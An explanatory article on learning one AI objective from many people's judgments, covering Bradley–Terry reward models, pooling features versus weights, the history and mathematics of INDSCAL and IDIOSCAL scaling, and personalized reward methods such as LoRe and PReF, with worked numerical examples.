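# Pooling Features, Weights or Both When Learning One Objective from Many People

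## Features, weights and four ways to pool them

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer, from what people choose or say, which objective an AI system should pursue. The data nearly always come from many people, who often disagree. They may have different priorities, as when two readers both notice that a chatbot's answer is frank and could do damage, but one minds the damage more. They may also notice different things, as when one reader sees a danger that the other does not. Psychologists who study judgment have been trying to separate these two sources of disagreement since the 1960s. AI developers face the same problem when they turn thousands of people's judgments into one training signal.

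Here, a *feature* is a property of an option that a person's judgment depends on, such as honesty or risk of harm. A person's *feature space* is the set of features that person uses, together with each option's position on them. A *weight* is how much a feature counts for a person, and in which direction. *Pooling* something means estimating it once for everybody instead of separately for each person.

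### From choices to scores

For some tasks, a program can check an AI system's work by comparing a mathematical answer with the right one or running tests on code, and developers can reward the system for passing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, points out that open-ended helpfulness mostly allows no such check. Developers instead fit a *reward model* to human judgments. This model gives each response a score, and developers train the AI system to raise that score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

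Most of the judgments are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly train only on which response won. The data are expensive (Lambert's example of a smaller contract is about $500,000), and many newer teams use judgments from AI models instead.

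Turning choices into scores takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), still dominates reward modelling. It assumes that every option has some positive strength p, and that people choose A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An option three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Neural networks put out numbers that can also be negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, writes the strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

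P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

Fitting uses the same rule to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the training program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the annotator's pick, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss. The loss is 0.31 if the picked response scores 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all the choices.

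Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". One limit is that, with a single r for everybody, the model can attribute differences between two annotators' choices only to chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this practice assumes annotators are interchangeable and a conflict between them is noise around a common truth.

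### From one score to weights and features

In the most common design, a language model turns the response into a long list of numbers, and one last layer computes the score by multiplying each number by a coefficient and adding up the products. Halpern and colleagues analyse the version in which the list stays fixed and training sets only the coefficients. They call this a convenient special case, since training often changes the list as well. Statisticians had a similar idea about paired comparisons in general. In A. Springall's variant of the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of an option's strength is a weighted sum of measured variables (*Bradley Terry model*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

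The numbers inside a language model have no names. To reason about people it helps to give them some, such as honesty and harm, and to add a subscript for the person:

sᵢ(o) = Σₖ wᵢₖ · fᵢₖ(o)

Here sᵢ(o) is the score of option o for person i, and fᵢₖ(o) is how much of feature k that person sees in the option. The weight wᵢₖ is person i's weight on feature k, which is negative if the person wants less of it. The sum is over all features. Replacing r with sᵢ in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that person i picks A over B.

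Recent work often gives each person their own weights but less often their own features, and the argument for person-specific features comes partly from robotics. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, start from the psychological finding that people attend to what matters for a task and ignore much of the rest. Someone watching a robot carry a mug of coffee may care about the angle of the mug and its distance from their belongings. If the robot's features cover only the efficiency of the movement, it will interpret every correction as being about efficiency, and may learn the wrong objective even when the feedback is good.

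The formula simplifies how people judge by adding features up, so a given amount of honesty counts the same however harmful the response is. The weights also represent both a person's priorities and how consistently they choose. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the priorities the same but makes the choices nearly certain. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the two by making each person's weights sum to 1 and representing consistency with a "temperature" that divides the difference in score. Its weights also cannot fall below zero. Freedman (2026) lifts that restriction in her experiments in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, because a feature that counts in an option's favour for some people counts against it for others.

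### Ann, Ben and Cem

Suppose three people compare two responses to a question. Response X answers frankly and carries some risk, so it has honesty 1 and harm 1. Response Y evades the question, so it has honesty 0 and harm 0 and scores 0 for everybody.

| Person | Weight on honesty | Weight on harm | Harm seen in X | Score of X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | X |
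| Ben | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Y |
| Cem | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Y |

Ben differs from Ann only in his priorities, and Cem differs from her only in seeing three times as much harm. The gap between X and Y is the same for Ben and Cem, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 73% chance of picking Y. Asking them the same question a hundred times would therefore not show which of them has different priorities from Ann and which sees more harm.

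They come apart when evidence arrives. Say a careful study persuades everyone that the harm in X is 1. Cem's score for X rises from −1 to 1, and he changes sides. Ben had put the harm at 1 all along, so the study gives him no reason to move. (He is not beyond the reach of evidence: he would switch if the harm turned out to be below one half.)

A single reward model fitted to these three choices, one for X and two for Y, scores X about 0.69 points below Y, the difference at which the formula gives X a one-in-three chance. A system trained on it will lean towards evasion. A model with personal weights but shared features can represent Ann correctly, but not Cem's view of the facts. Because the harm in X is fixed at 1 for everybody, the model can fit his choice only through his priorities, for instance by giving him a weight of −3 on harm, and it will still predict Y after he has read the study.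 Choices alone cannot show whether Cem chose Y because of his priorities or his view of the facts.

Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined hundreds of expert conversations about AI risk and found that the opposing sides disagree about forecasts and causal mechanisms, and rarely about current facts. This puts most of them closer to Cem than to Ben, though on AI companionship they also disagree about definitions and values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example much closer to reward modelling, in which a labeler compares a risky first step with a safe one. The labeler prefers the risky step only if they believe that the AI agent can handle what follows, so changing that belief reverses the label even though the rewards stay the same.

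### The four options

Weights can be common or personal, and so can features, which leaves four ways to set up the estimation.

| What to pool | Score of option o for person i | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both features and weights | Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(o) | Comparisons from anybody, with no record of who made them |
| Features only | Σₖ wᵢₖ · fₖ(o) | Comparisons labelled by person: many people to learn the features, then a few comparisons from each newcomer |
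| Neither | Σₖ wᵢₖ · fᵢₖ(o) | Many comparisons from every person, or direct questions about what each one notices |
| Weights only | Σₖ wₖ · fᵢₖ(o) | Comparisons plus each person's own estimates of the features, ideally before and after seeing evidence |

Pooling both features and weights is the standard practice described above. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless. Each annotator weighed these three features in their own way, but OpenAI then collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes.

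Pooling only the features has become the most popular way to personalise a reward model. INDSCAL, a scaling model from psychometrics, also shares features across people and gives each person their own weights. In Freedman's version, all users share a small set of score functions, called *reward bases*, and each user is represented by a list of weights on them. Training learns the bases and the weights together from comparisons labelled with the annotator's identity. Adding a new user then takes little data. Freedman cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights. However, the bases have no predefined meaning, so none of them is guaranteed to represent "harm".

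In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) give the features their meaning in advance by asking people for more comparisons. Each person compares two courses of action overall, then compares the same two on each value. The extra answers show directly whether people agree on what counts as, say, benevolent. The method still assumes near-consensus on this within a society, though the researchers concede that individual interpretations could differ. The method also sorts people into groups with shared weights, a compromise between pooling the weights and keeping them personal.

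One option is to pool neither features nor weights. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. Such a model can fit any peculiarity of that user, but it uses no data from the others, so each user has to supply enough comparisons to train it. Bobu and colleagues mention a compromise for robots that serve several people, in which the robot first learns a representation that covers everybody's features and then specialises it to each individual.

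The last option treats everyone as if they might be like Ann. If people share their weights and differ only in what they believe about the options, better information should make their choices more alike, and a developer could work out what they would choose with it. Comparisons do not record these beliefs, so someone has to ask people what they believe.

The number of unknowns depends mostly on whether the features are pooled. With 1,000 people, 5 features and 200 options, a rough count of one unknown per weight and per feature value gives 1,005 unknowns when both are pooled and 6,000 when only the features are. Making both personal raises the count to 1,005,000, and pooling just the weights lowers that only to 1,000,005. A network that computes features from the text has far fewer unknowns, but personal features still add many more than personal weights do, whether or not the weights are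 pooled.

### Estimating people's objectives and combining them

Even when we know what Ann, Ben and Cem each want, we still have to decide what a system that serves all three should do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take up a scheme by Liscio and colleagues that first finds the values relevant to a society, then estimates each member's value system, and only then aggregates those systems. Freedman's pipeline keeps estimation and aggregation separate in working code. It first estimates personal reward models, then a jury of those models ranks the candidate responses and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. A developer can replace the voting rule without estimating the reward models again.

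Pooling both means learning shared features and shared weights at once. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting one reward is already a way of aggregating their preferences. With unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, the fitted reward ranks responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. A developer who chooses the loss function therefore also chooses that voting rule, perhaps without intending to.

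The choice of rule can decide the outcome. In the example, X loses to Y by two votes to one and also on the sum of the scores, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Tripling Ann's weights leaves the vote the same but changes the sum to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so X wins under that rule. More data about Ann would not show which rule is right, and the sum makes sense only if a point means as much for Ann as for Ben.

The data a developer records also limits which rules it can use. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per person, a population in which everybody is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two strong and opposite preferences. A developer needs to tell those populations apart to use a rule that favours broad approval over polarising outcomes. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, if the records show which two came from the same person.

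## How individual-differences scaling separates shared dimensions from personal weights

Most psychologists adopted INDSCAL (individual differences scaling) to separate features from weights. It pools only the features, which scaling studies call dimensions. Unlike a reward model, it starts from judgments of how alike two things are, not which one is better.

### Maps from judgments of similarity

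Multidimensional scaling turns judgments of how different things are into a map, much as one could map a county from a table of distances between its towns. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) illustrates the method with an experiment by Rothkopf, in which 598 people who knew no Morse code listened to pairs of signals and judged whether the two were the same. Scaling puts two signals close together if listeners often confused them. On the map of 36 signals, one direction corresponds to the length of a signal and another to its mix of dots and dashes, although the program used only the confusion rates. To treat such a map as a model of the mind, one has to assume that people compare two things dimension by dimension and then combine the differences into a single distance.

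Early researchers usually averaged people's judgments before drawing the map. Willem Heiser, a psychometrician at Leiden University, explains in a commentary for the Psychometric Society that they assumed everyone used the same dimensions and treated differences between people as random variation. (Halpern and colleagues describe much the same assumption in reward modelling.) One exception was Tucker and Messick's 1963 points-of-view analysis, which drew a separate map for each type of judge.

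C. B. Horan proposed an intermediate model in which everyone shares one map but each person can weight its dimensions differently. He submitted his paper in September 1964 but died in a road accident before finishing his doctorate, and his supervisor, John Ross, got the paper published in 1969. In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang of Bell Laboratories published a way to estimate the whole model, including the weights, and the model has been called INDSCAL ever since.

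### The weighted distance

In the notation used above for scores, the distance between options A and B for person i is

dᵢ(A, B) = √( Σₖ wᵢₖ · (fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))² )

The position of A on dimension k is fₖ(A), with no subscript for the person, because it is the same for everyone. The weight wᵢₖ is normally zero or more. If all of a person's weights are 1, the formula gives the ordinary distance on the map, and a weight of zero removes a dimension for that person.

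A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), so B differs from A only on the first dimension and C differs from A only on the second. Dana gives both dimensions a weight of 1, while Eli gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.0625.

| Pair | Difference on dimension 1 | Difference on dimension 2 | Distance for Dana | Distance for Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
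| A and C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.16 |

Dana finds B closer to A than C is, and Eli finds the opposite, although they agree on where the three options lie on the shared map. Each person's private map is the shared map with each dimension scaled by the square root of that person's weight for it, because the weight multiplies a squared difference. The square root of 0.0625 is 0.25, so Eli's map is Dana's map shrunk to a quarter of its height.

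An INDSCAL weight has a size but no direction, whereas a weight in a reward model can be negative. A large weight on honesty would mean that Eli sees a frank answer and an evasive one as very different, whichever he prefers.

### From distances to products

A researcher knows only the judged distances and has to recover the positions and weights from them. The first step is to square every distance, which removes the square root. The second is *double centring*, which multiplies each squared distance by −½, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column in that person's table, and adds back the mean of the whole table.

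Squaring Dana's distance of 3 between A and B and multiplying by −½ gives −4.5. Subtracting the mean of A's row (−4.17) and the mean of B's column (−5.67), then adding the overall mean (−5.56), gives −4.5 + 4.17 + 5.67 − 5.56 = −0.22. The same steps turn Eli's distance between A and B into −1.89.

These numbers are weighted scalar products. To get the scalar product of two points, one multiplies their coordinates on each dimension and adds up the results, and in INDSCAL each dimension's product also carries the person's weight:

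bᵢ(A, B) = Σₖ wᵢₖ · fₖ(A) · fₖ(B)

Measured from the centre of the map, which is (1, 1.33) in the example, A is at (−1, −1.33) and B is at (2, −1.33). The first dimension contributes −1 × 2 = −2 to their scalar product, and the second contributes −1.33 × −1.33 = 1.78. Dana counts both in full and gets −0.22. Eli counts only a sixteenth of the second and gets −2 + 0.11 = −1.89. Double centring has produced both numbers from the distances alone.

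The gain is that the formula is now a plain sum, in which each person's weights multiply products that are the same for everybody.

### CANDECOMP and alternating least squares

If the positions were known, finding Eli's weights would take no more than a regression. His scalar product for A and B is −1.89, and for A and C it is 0.78. C lies at (−1, 2.67) from the centre, so his two weights have to satisfy

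−2 · w₁ + 1.78 · w₂ = −1.89
1 · w₁ − 3.56 · w₂ = 0.78

and the solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.0625. Real judgments contain errors, so a program uses all the pairs and looks for the weights that make the sum of squared errors smallest.

The positions are unknown as well, though, and they are harder to find because they enter the formula twice. For the product of A with itself they even enter as a square, which an ordinary regression cannot handle. Carroll and Chang got round this by pretending that the two appearances are two different lists of numbers:

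zᵢ(A, B) = Σₖ aᵢₖ · bₖ(A) · cₖ(B)

They called this model CANDECOMP, for canonical decomposition. It breaks a three-way table (people by options by options) into three lists for each dimension: one number per person in a, and one number per option in each of b and c. With any two of these fixed, the formula is linear in the third, so regression works again. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a guess for a, b and c.
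2. Keep b and c fixed and find the best a by regression.
3. Keep a and c fixed and find the best b.
4. Keep a and b fixed and find the best c.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit hardly improves.

The difference between A and B is the same in either order, so each person's table is symmetric and b and c should come out alike. The program then takes the weights from a and the shared positions from b. Heiser, in the Psychometric Society commentary, calls this "a stroke of genius", though he adds that others had come close. Richard Harshman independently developed the same model under the name PARAFAC, and a colleague of the statistician Herman Wold had described the full algorithm in 1969.

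This kind of procedure is called alternating least squares. Its most useful property, as Takane, Young and de Leeuw (1977) point out in *Nonmetric Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling*, is that no round can make the fit worse. Each regression picks the best values for its own list, and the current values are always among the candidates. It can still settle on a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, so it is prudent to run it from several starting guesses.

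Takane and colleagues also objected that Carroll and Chang's program minimises errors in the scalar products, which are a transformation of people's judgments, rather than errors in the judgments themselves. It also needs judgments on a proper numerical scale, with none missing. The program by Takane and colleagues fits the squared distances directly, and it accepts data that have missing answers or that only rank the pairs from most to least alike. Since then, the name INDSCAL has referred both to Carroll and Chang's program and to the model of shared dimensions and personal weights, which other programs fit differently.

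### Why the axes cannot turn

An ordinary scaling map can be rotated by any angle without changing the distances between its points, so the analyst has to decide which directions are meaningful. For example, a map of chatbot responses with one axis for honesty and one for harm would fit equally well after a 45-degree rotation, but each axis would then be a mixture of the two. This is a serious problem for value learning, because a developer who wants to know how much someone minds harm needs an axis that represents harm alone.

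Personal weights fix the direction of the axes. If we turn the axes of the small map by 45 degrees and leave the three points in place, the lines from A to B and from A to C both run exactly halfway between the new axes. Each squared distance therefore splits evenly between the axes, into 4.5 and 4.5 for A and B and into 8 and 8 for A and C. For a person with weights u and v on the new axes, the squared distances are 4.5(u + v) and 8(u + v), so C is always a third further from A than B is. This fits Dana, who puts C at 4 and B at 3, but it cannot fit Eli, who puts C at 1 and B at 3. Only the original axes fit both of them.

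The argument depends on Eli being different. If everybody had weights in the same proportion as Dana's, any axes would do. With error-free data, two conditions are enough to fix the axes. No dimension's list of weights, read across people, may be a multiple of another dimension's list, and no dimension's positions may be a weighted sum of the positions on the others. Two people can be sufficient, as Dana and Eli are. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, call the result "dimensional uniqueness" and credit the proofs to Harshman and to Joseph Kruskal. What stays open is the order of the dimensions, which end of each counts as positive, and the units. (Doubling all positions on a dimension and dividing everybody's weight on it by four changes nothing, so the program has to set the units by convention.)

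Heiser (2016) points out, in the slides for his commentary, that Horan neither estimated the weights nor solved the rotation problem. Horan's procedure averaged the scalar products over all participants and derived the map from the average, which removed the differences between people that determine the axes. For example, the average of Dana's and Eli's tables is identical to the table of one person with weights of 1 and 0.53, and any axes fit a single person's table equally well.

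Heiser traces the underlying idea to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1944 proposed a principle of "parallel proportional profiles". Roughly, a real factor should appear in different data sets with the same pattern, but stronger in some than in others. An axis that merely fits one data set need not recur in this way.

With real judgments, uniqueness is a matter of degree. If people's weights are nearly proportional, small errors in the judgments will largely determine where the axes fall. The proof also assumes that the model is correct. INDSCAL will normally return one best set of axes even for people who share no dimensions, so a unique answer is not evidence that the dimensions are shared.

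Still, fixed axes were the main attraction. Takane and colleagues praise the model for strictly separating what people share from what is particular to each person, and say that axes that can't be rotated make it "even more attractive". Decades later, Groenen and Borg attribute its many applications in the social sciences to the promise of finding "the" dimensions, a promise that weakened when stepwise procedures such as PINDIS showed that rotated versions of the shared space often explain the data almost as well.

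### IDIOSCAL

Carroll and Chang themselves proposed a freer model, IDIOSCAL, in 1972. It lets each person turn the shared dimensions before stretching them. With two dimensions, and with Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the differences between two options, the squared distance becomes

p · Δ₁² + q · Δ₂² + 2r · Δ₁ · Δ₂

where p, q and r are numbers for one person. INDSCAL is the special case in which r is zero for everybody.

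A third judge, Fay, shows what the extra term can do. Her p and q are both 0.5 and her r is 0.4, which is equivalent to weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on axes turned by 45 degrees. Her distances are 2.12 between A and B, 2.83 between A and C, and 1.70 between B and C, so she finds B and C more like each other than like A. No INDSCAL weights on the original axes could make B and C the closest pair, because B lies on one axis and C on the other, so the squared distance between them is always the sum of their squared distances from A.

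If the dimensions were honesty and harm, and A were the evasive, harmless answer, Fay would mainly notice how much an answer differed from saying nothing. She would hardly care whether the difference came from being frank or from being dangerous.

IDIOSCAL's extra freedom requires more numbers per person and gives up the fixed axes. With five dimensions, INDSCAL needs five weights for each person, while IDIOSCAL needs 15 numbers. De Leeuw (2019), in *Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling*, notes that the IDIOSCAL solution is "far from unique". The analyst can rotate or even shear the shared map in any way and undo the change in each person's own transformation, leaving the distances the same. The shared axes therefore have no meaning until the analyst adds a further condition. Harshman's PARAFAC2 is one compromise. According to Carroll and Arabie, it allows the dimensions to be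 correlated but keeps the angles between them the same for everybody. Statistical software still offers both INDSCAL and IDIOSCAL (Rusch, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2025).

Comparing INDSCAL with IDIOSCAL takes at least three people. One of de Leeuw's examples uses judgments of rectangles by 42 people, combined into just two tables, one for each group of 21. The misfit (the sum of squared differences between the judgments and the fitted distances) is 0.087 if both groups have to use the same map, and 0.055 with either INDSCAL or IDIOSCAL. With two tables a tie is inevitable, because by a theorem of linear algebra there is always a set of axes on which two people (or two groups) differ only by stretching. De Leeuw instead explains the tie by the fitted transformations, which involve hardly any rotation. INDSCAL would fit Dana and Fay perfectly well on Fay's axes, and only adding Eli shows that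 the three of them have no such axes in common.

### Helm's colours

A better test comes from colour vision, where there is an independent reason to expect that some people have a weaker dimension than others. Around 1960 Carl Helm asked people to judge the differences between ten coloured chips, which he presented in threes. R Documentation's *helm* describes the version of the data in use today. It covers 14 people, ten with normal colour vision and four who are red–green deficient in varying degrees. Two of the 14 did the experiment twice, so there are 16 tables of 45 distances each. (Helm and Tucker (1960), in *Individual Differences in the Structure of Color Perception*, report nine people with normal vision and four with deficient vision, so they seem to have used a slightly smaller set.)

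De Leeuw fitted three models to these tables, each with two dimensions:

| Model | What each person has of their own | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| No individual differences | Nothing | 0.078 |
| INDSCAL | Two weights | 0.046 |
| IDIOSCAL | Two weights and a rotation | 0.043 |

Personal weights remove about 41% of the common map's misfit. Letting each person rotate the dimensions as well removes only a further 4%, even though IDIOSCAL includes INDSCAL as a special case and so its best fit can never be worse. With sixteen tables, the two models could have differed much more, so their similar fit is informative. Most of the improvement available from personalizing these people's maps comes from stretching and shrinking them along shared axes.

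De Leeuw fitted and scored the models on the same judgments, so the figures do not show how well any model would predict new ones. The improvement from 0.078 to 0.046 also may not be entirely due to differences in what people notice. Someone who gives larger numbers throughout will get larger weights on both dimensions, unless the analyst has first put everyone's numbers on the same scale.

In his own analysis, which predates INDSCAL, Helm found that people with normal vision produced very similar maps, close to the standard Munsell arrangement of colours, while the maps of colour-deficient people had, as one would expect, a shortened red–green axis. INDSCAL represents a shortened axis by a small weight, so a red–green axis half as long as the shared one has a weight of a quarter. De Leeuw's fit reports the stretching factors instead of the weights. They range from about 0.6 to 1.4 over both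 dimensions, so nobody's red–green axis disappears. He also calculated how far each person's two factors could move before the misfit rose by 0.2%. The permitted region had nearly the same size and orientation for all 16 tables, so the fit determines the factors of the colour-deficient people about as precisely as everyone else's.

Chang and Carroll returned to colour in 1980, using 26 chips and people with several kinds of colour deficiency. *In Memoriam, J. Douglas Carroll* (Heiser, 2013) reports that they showed INDSCAL could detect colour-blindness. They also argued that the model can include many dimensions because the number of unknowns grows slowly relative to the data.

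However, shrinking one axis does not capture everything about deficient colour vision. Helm needed more than two dimensions to fit his colour-deficient participants' judgements, apparently because they underestimated large differences, especially between red and green. This may only reflect how they used the scale. But *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers* (2005) reports a dimension that people with normal vision lack, which no weight on a shared dimension can represent.

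The colour data also show that a weight can reflect perception as well as priorities, since the low red–green weights reflect what a person's eyes can tell apart. The distance formula squares differences, so seeing half as much red–green difference between any two colours has the same effect as seeing all of it and counting it a quarter as much. Scores involve no squaring, so seeing half as much of a feature has the same effect as counting it half as much. If Cem saw three times as much harm as Ann in every response, a tripled weight on harm would therefore fit all his choices, as long as his beliefs stayed the same. It would not fit them all if he saw extra harm only in some responses.

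### How students saw twelve nations

Carroll and Chang's 1970 paper demonstrated INDSCAL on two datasets collected by colleagues at Bell Laboratories, Sandy Pruzansky's on sounds and Mike Wish's on nations. Wish's data are closer to questions of value. In 1968 he had 18 students rate the similarity of 12 nations, two at a time, on a scale from 1 to 9, and let them decide what to base their ratings on.

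The first two dimensions INDSCAL found corresponded to political alignment, with communist countries at one end, and to economic development. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart on political alignment but close together on development. They would therefore seem very different to a student who gave most weight to politics and fairly similar to one who gave most weight to development.

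Wish also knew whether the students were hawks, doves or moderates on the Vietnam War. Hawks tended to put more weight on political alignment, and doves on economic development. When Carroll and Chang plotted each student's two weights against each other, a 45-degree line separated the hawks from the doves, with moderates on both sides.

The program was given no information about the students' views of the war, so this is decent evidence that the weights reflect something real about them. The evidence comes from only 18 students, though, and doesn't show whether their politics shaped how they saw the world or the other way round. Where the students fall relative to the 45-degree line depends on the units the program used for the two dimensions. Changing those units would multiply every student's ratio of politics weight to development weight by the same number, so the hawks would still have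 the higher ratios.

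## The case for shared features and personal weights

Wish's twelve nations make 66 pairs, few enough for one student to rate them all. A chatbot can give far more responses than any user will see, and most users will judge a handful at best. A personalised reward model therefore has to learn most of what matters about each person from other people's choices, and sharing the features makes that possible.

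Supporters of shared features and personal weights argue mostly from the faults of the alternatives. A single reward model treats disagreement as noise. Training a separate model for each person typically takes thousands of comparisons per person, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that sorting users by demographics or personality overlooks the variation within each group. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that people's preferences are more complex than the features developers choose, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

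The case also has a psychological premise. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) assume in *One for All* that people usually agree on which items are alike, whatever their preferences. If that is right, "the metric comes for free" once the features have been learned from the crowd, and learning them again for each person is wasted effort.

### A table of people and comparisons

Ann has a weight of 2 on honesty and −1 on harm, and Ben has 1 and −2. Add Gus, with 1 and −1, and suppose that all three see the same features in three pairs of responses. The first response in each pair is the franker and more harmful one. Its lead is 1 unit of honesty and 1 of harm in pair 1, 2 of honesty and 1 of harm in pair 2, and 1 of honesty and 3 of harm in pair 3. Its lead in score is then:

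| Person | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Gus | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The third column is always five times the first minus twice the second (for Ann, 5 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −1). The same rule holds for anybody who judges by these two features, whatever their weights, so a newcomer's first two entries determine the third and every later one. Mathematicians call such a table *low-rank*. However large it grows, it is the product of two thin tables, one with two weights per person and one with two feature differences per pair.

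Real data show only which response won each comparison, and most cells are empty. Recommender systems have long filled in tables like this from scattered ratings, and Bose and colleagues do the same for language models. But here the table has far more columns, because a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments allows 32,000²⁰⁴⁸ possible texts of 2,048 fragments. A neural network therefore has to compute the features from the text, so that it can score responses nobody has judged.

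### How LoRe and PReF learn the basis

LoRe and PReF (the method of Shenfeld and colleagues) both learn a reward basis and personal weights, but they fit them differently.

In LoRe's experiments, a frozen reward model turns the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a matrix reduces these to a few basis scores. Training adjusts the matrix and everybody's weights together to lower the Bradley–Terry loss. It averages the loss within each person before adding up across people, so someone with 500 comparisons counts no more than someone with five. (LoRe's first published accuracy figures later needed correction, and the section on predicting choices takes them up.)

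LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. A basis of 3 × honesty and −3 × harm still fits Ann, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and Ben, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Gus cares equally about both features, so his weights are 1/2 and 1/2, which gives him coefficients of 1.5 on honesty and −1.5 on harm instead of his true 1 and −1. The model gets the balance between the two features right but predicts that he will choose more consistently than he does, unless the basis includes a spare function that can take the remaining weight.

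PReF lets weights have any sign and size. Training has to find both the weights and the basis scores, which are multiplied together, and different random starting points can lead to quite different solutions. PReF therefore starts with the table of recorded choices, with a 1 for each win and a 0 for each loss, and uses singular value decomposition to find a low-rank table close to it. This gives rough weights and basis scores, which training then refines with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets the scale, which the choices don't determine. Many other ways of remixing the basis also fit the choices equally well, which limits what choices can reveal. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the starting table or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

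This procedure needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. Most public datasets have few such overlaps, so the researchers had to use language models to simulate users in many of their experiments.

### Finding a newcomer's weights

Once the basis is fixed, the feature differences in any pair are known, so only the newcomer's few weights have to be estimated. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it leaves everyone else's weights unchanged. LoRe minimises the same loss as before over the newcomer's answers, while PReF again adds its penalty.

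PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer it updates a matrix H that records how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

H = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) · φₛφₛᵀ + βI

Here φₛ is the list of feature differences in question s, pₛ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so a question whose answer the model can already predict adds little. The next question should be the one with the largest φᵀH⁻¹φ.

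Suppose a newcomer has answered three questions in which the responses differed by 1 in honesty and not at all in harm, each with a predicted probability of 50%. With β = 0.25, H is 3 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.25 = 1 for honesty and only 0.25 for harm. A fourth question about honesty would score 1/1 = 1, and one about harm would score 1/0.25 = 4, so PReF asks about harm. It has a language model write two responses at opposite ends of the least-known direction, so it doesn't need to find a suitable pair among existing ones. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

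### What PReF's experiments found

Shenfeld and colleagues built their first dataset from seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as a preference for long or short answers. Each simulated user had two traits, which makes 84 users, and a language model made 100 choices for each user. The second dataset was PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from about 1,500 people around the world. The researchers added simulated judgments to it until each prompt had 50.

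With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF separated preferred from rejected responses 10–15% better than a single reward model did, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. On PRISM, responses generated from participants' own written descriptions of the chatbot they wanted beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, with a language model as judge. PReF reached 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten, so a few choices seem to be a better guide to people's tastes than their own descriptions.

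The simulated users with two traits each were bound to fit a small shared basis, because the researchers had built them from one. A study of 28 volunteers is better evidence. Each volunteer chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned their weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, they chose between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default one, without being told that anything had changed. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

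The shared features in this study came from simulated users and carried over to real ones, at least for style. But the personalized answers were compared with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers tuned to the average volunteer, so some of the wins could come from a style that nearly everybody liked.

### Treating the weights as uncertain

PRISM's users have 5.7 conversations each on average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that LoRe and PReF estimate a new user's weights from only that person's few conversations, then treat the estimate as certain. Their method, VRF, replaces the single estimate with a normal distribution in a space that all users share.

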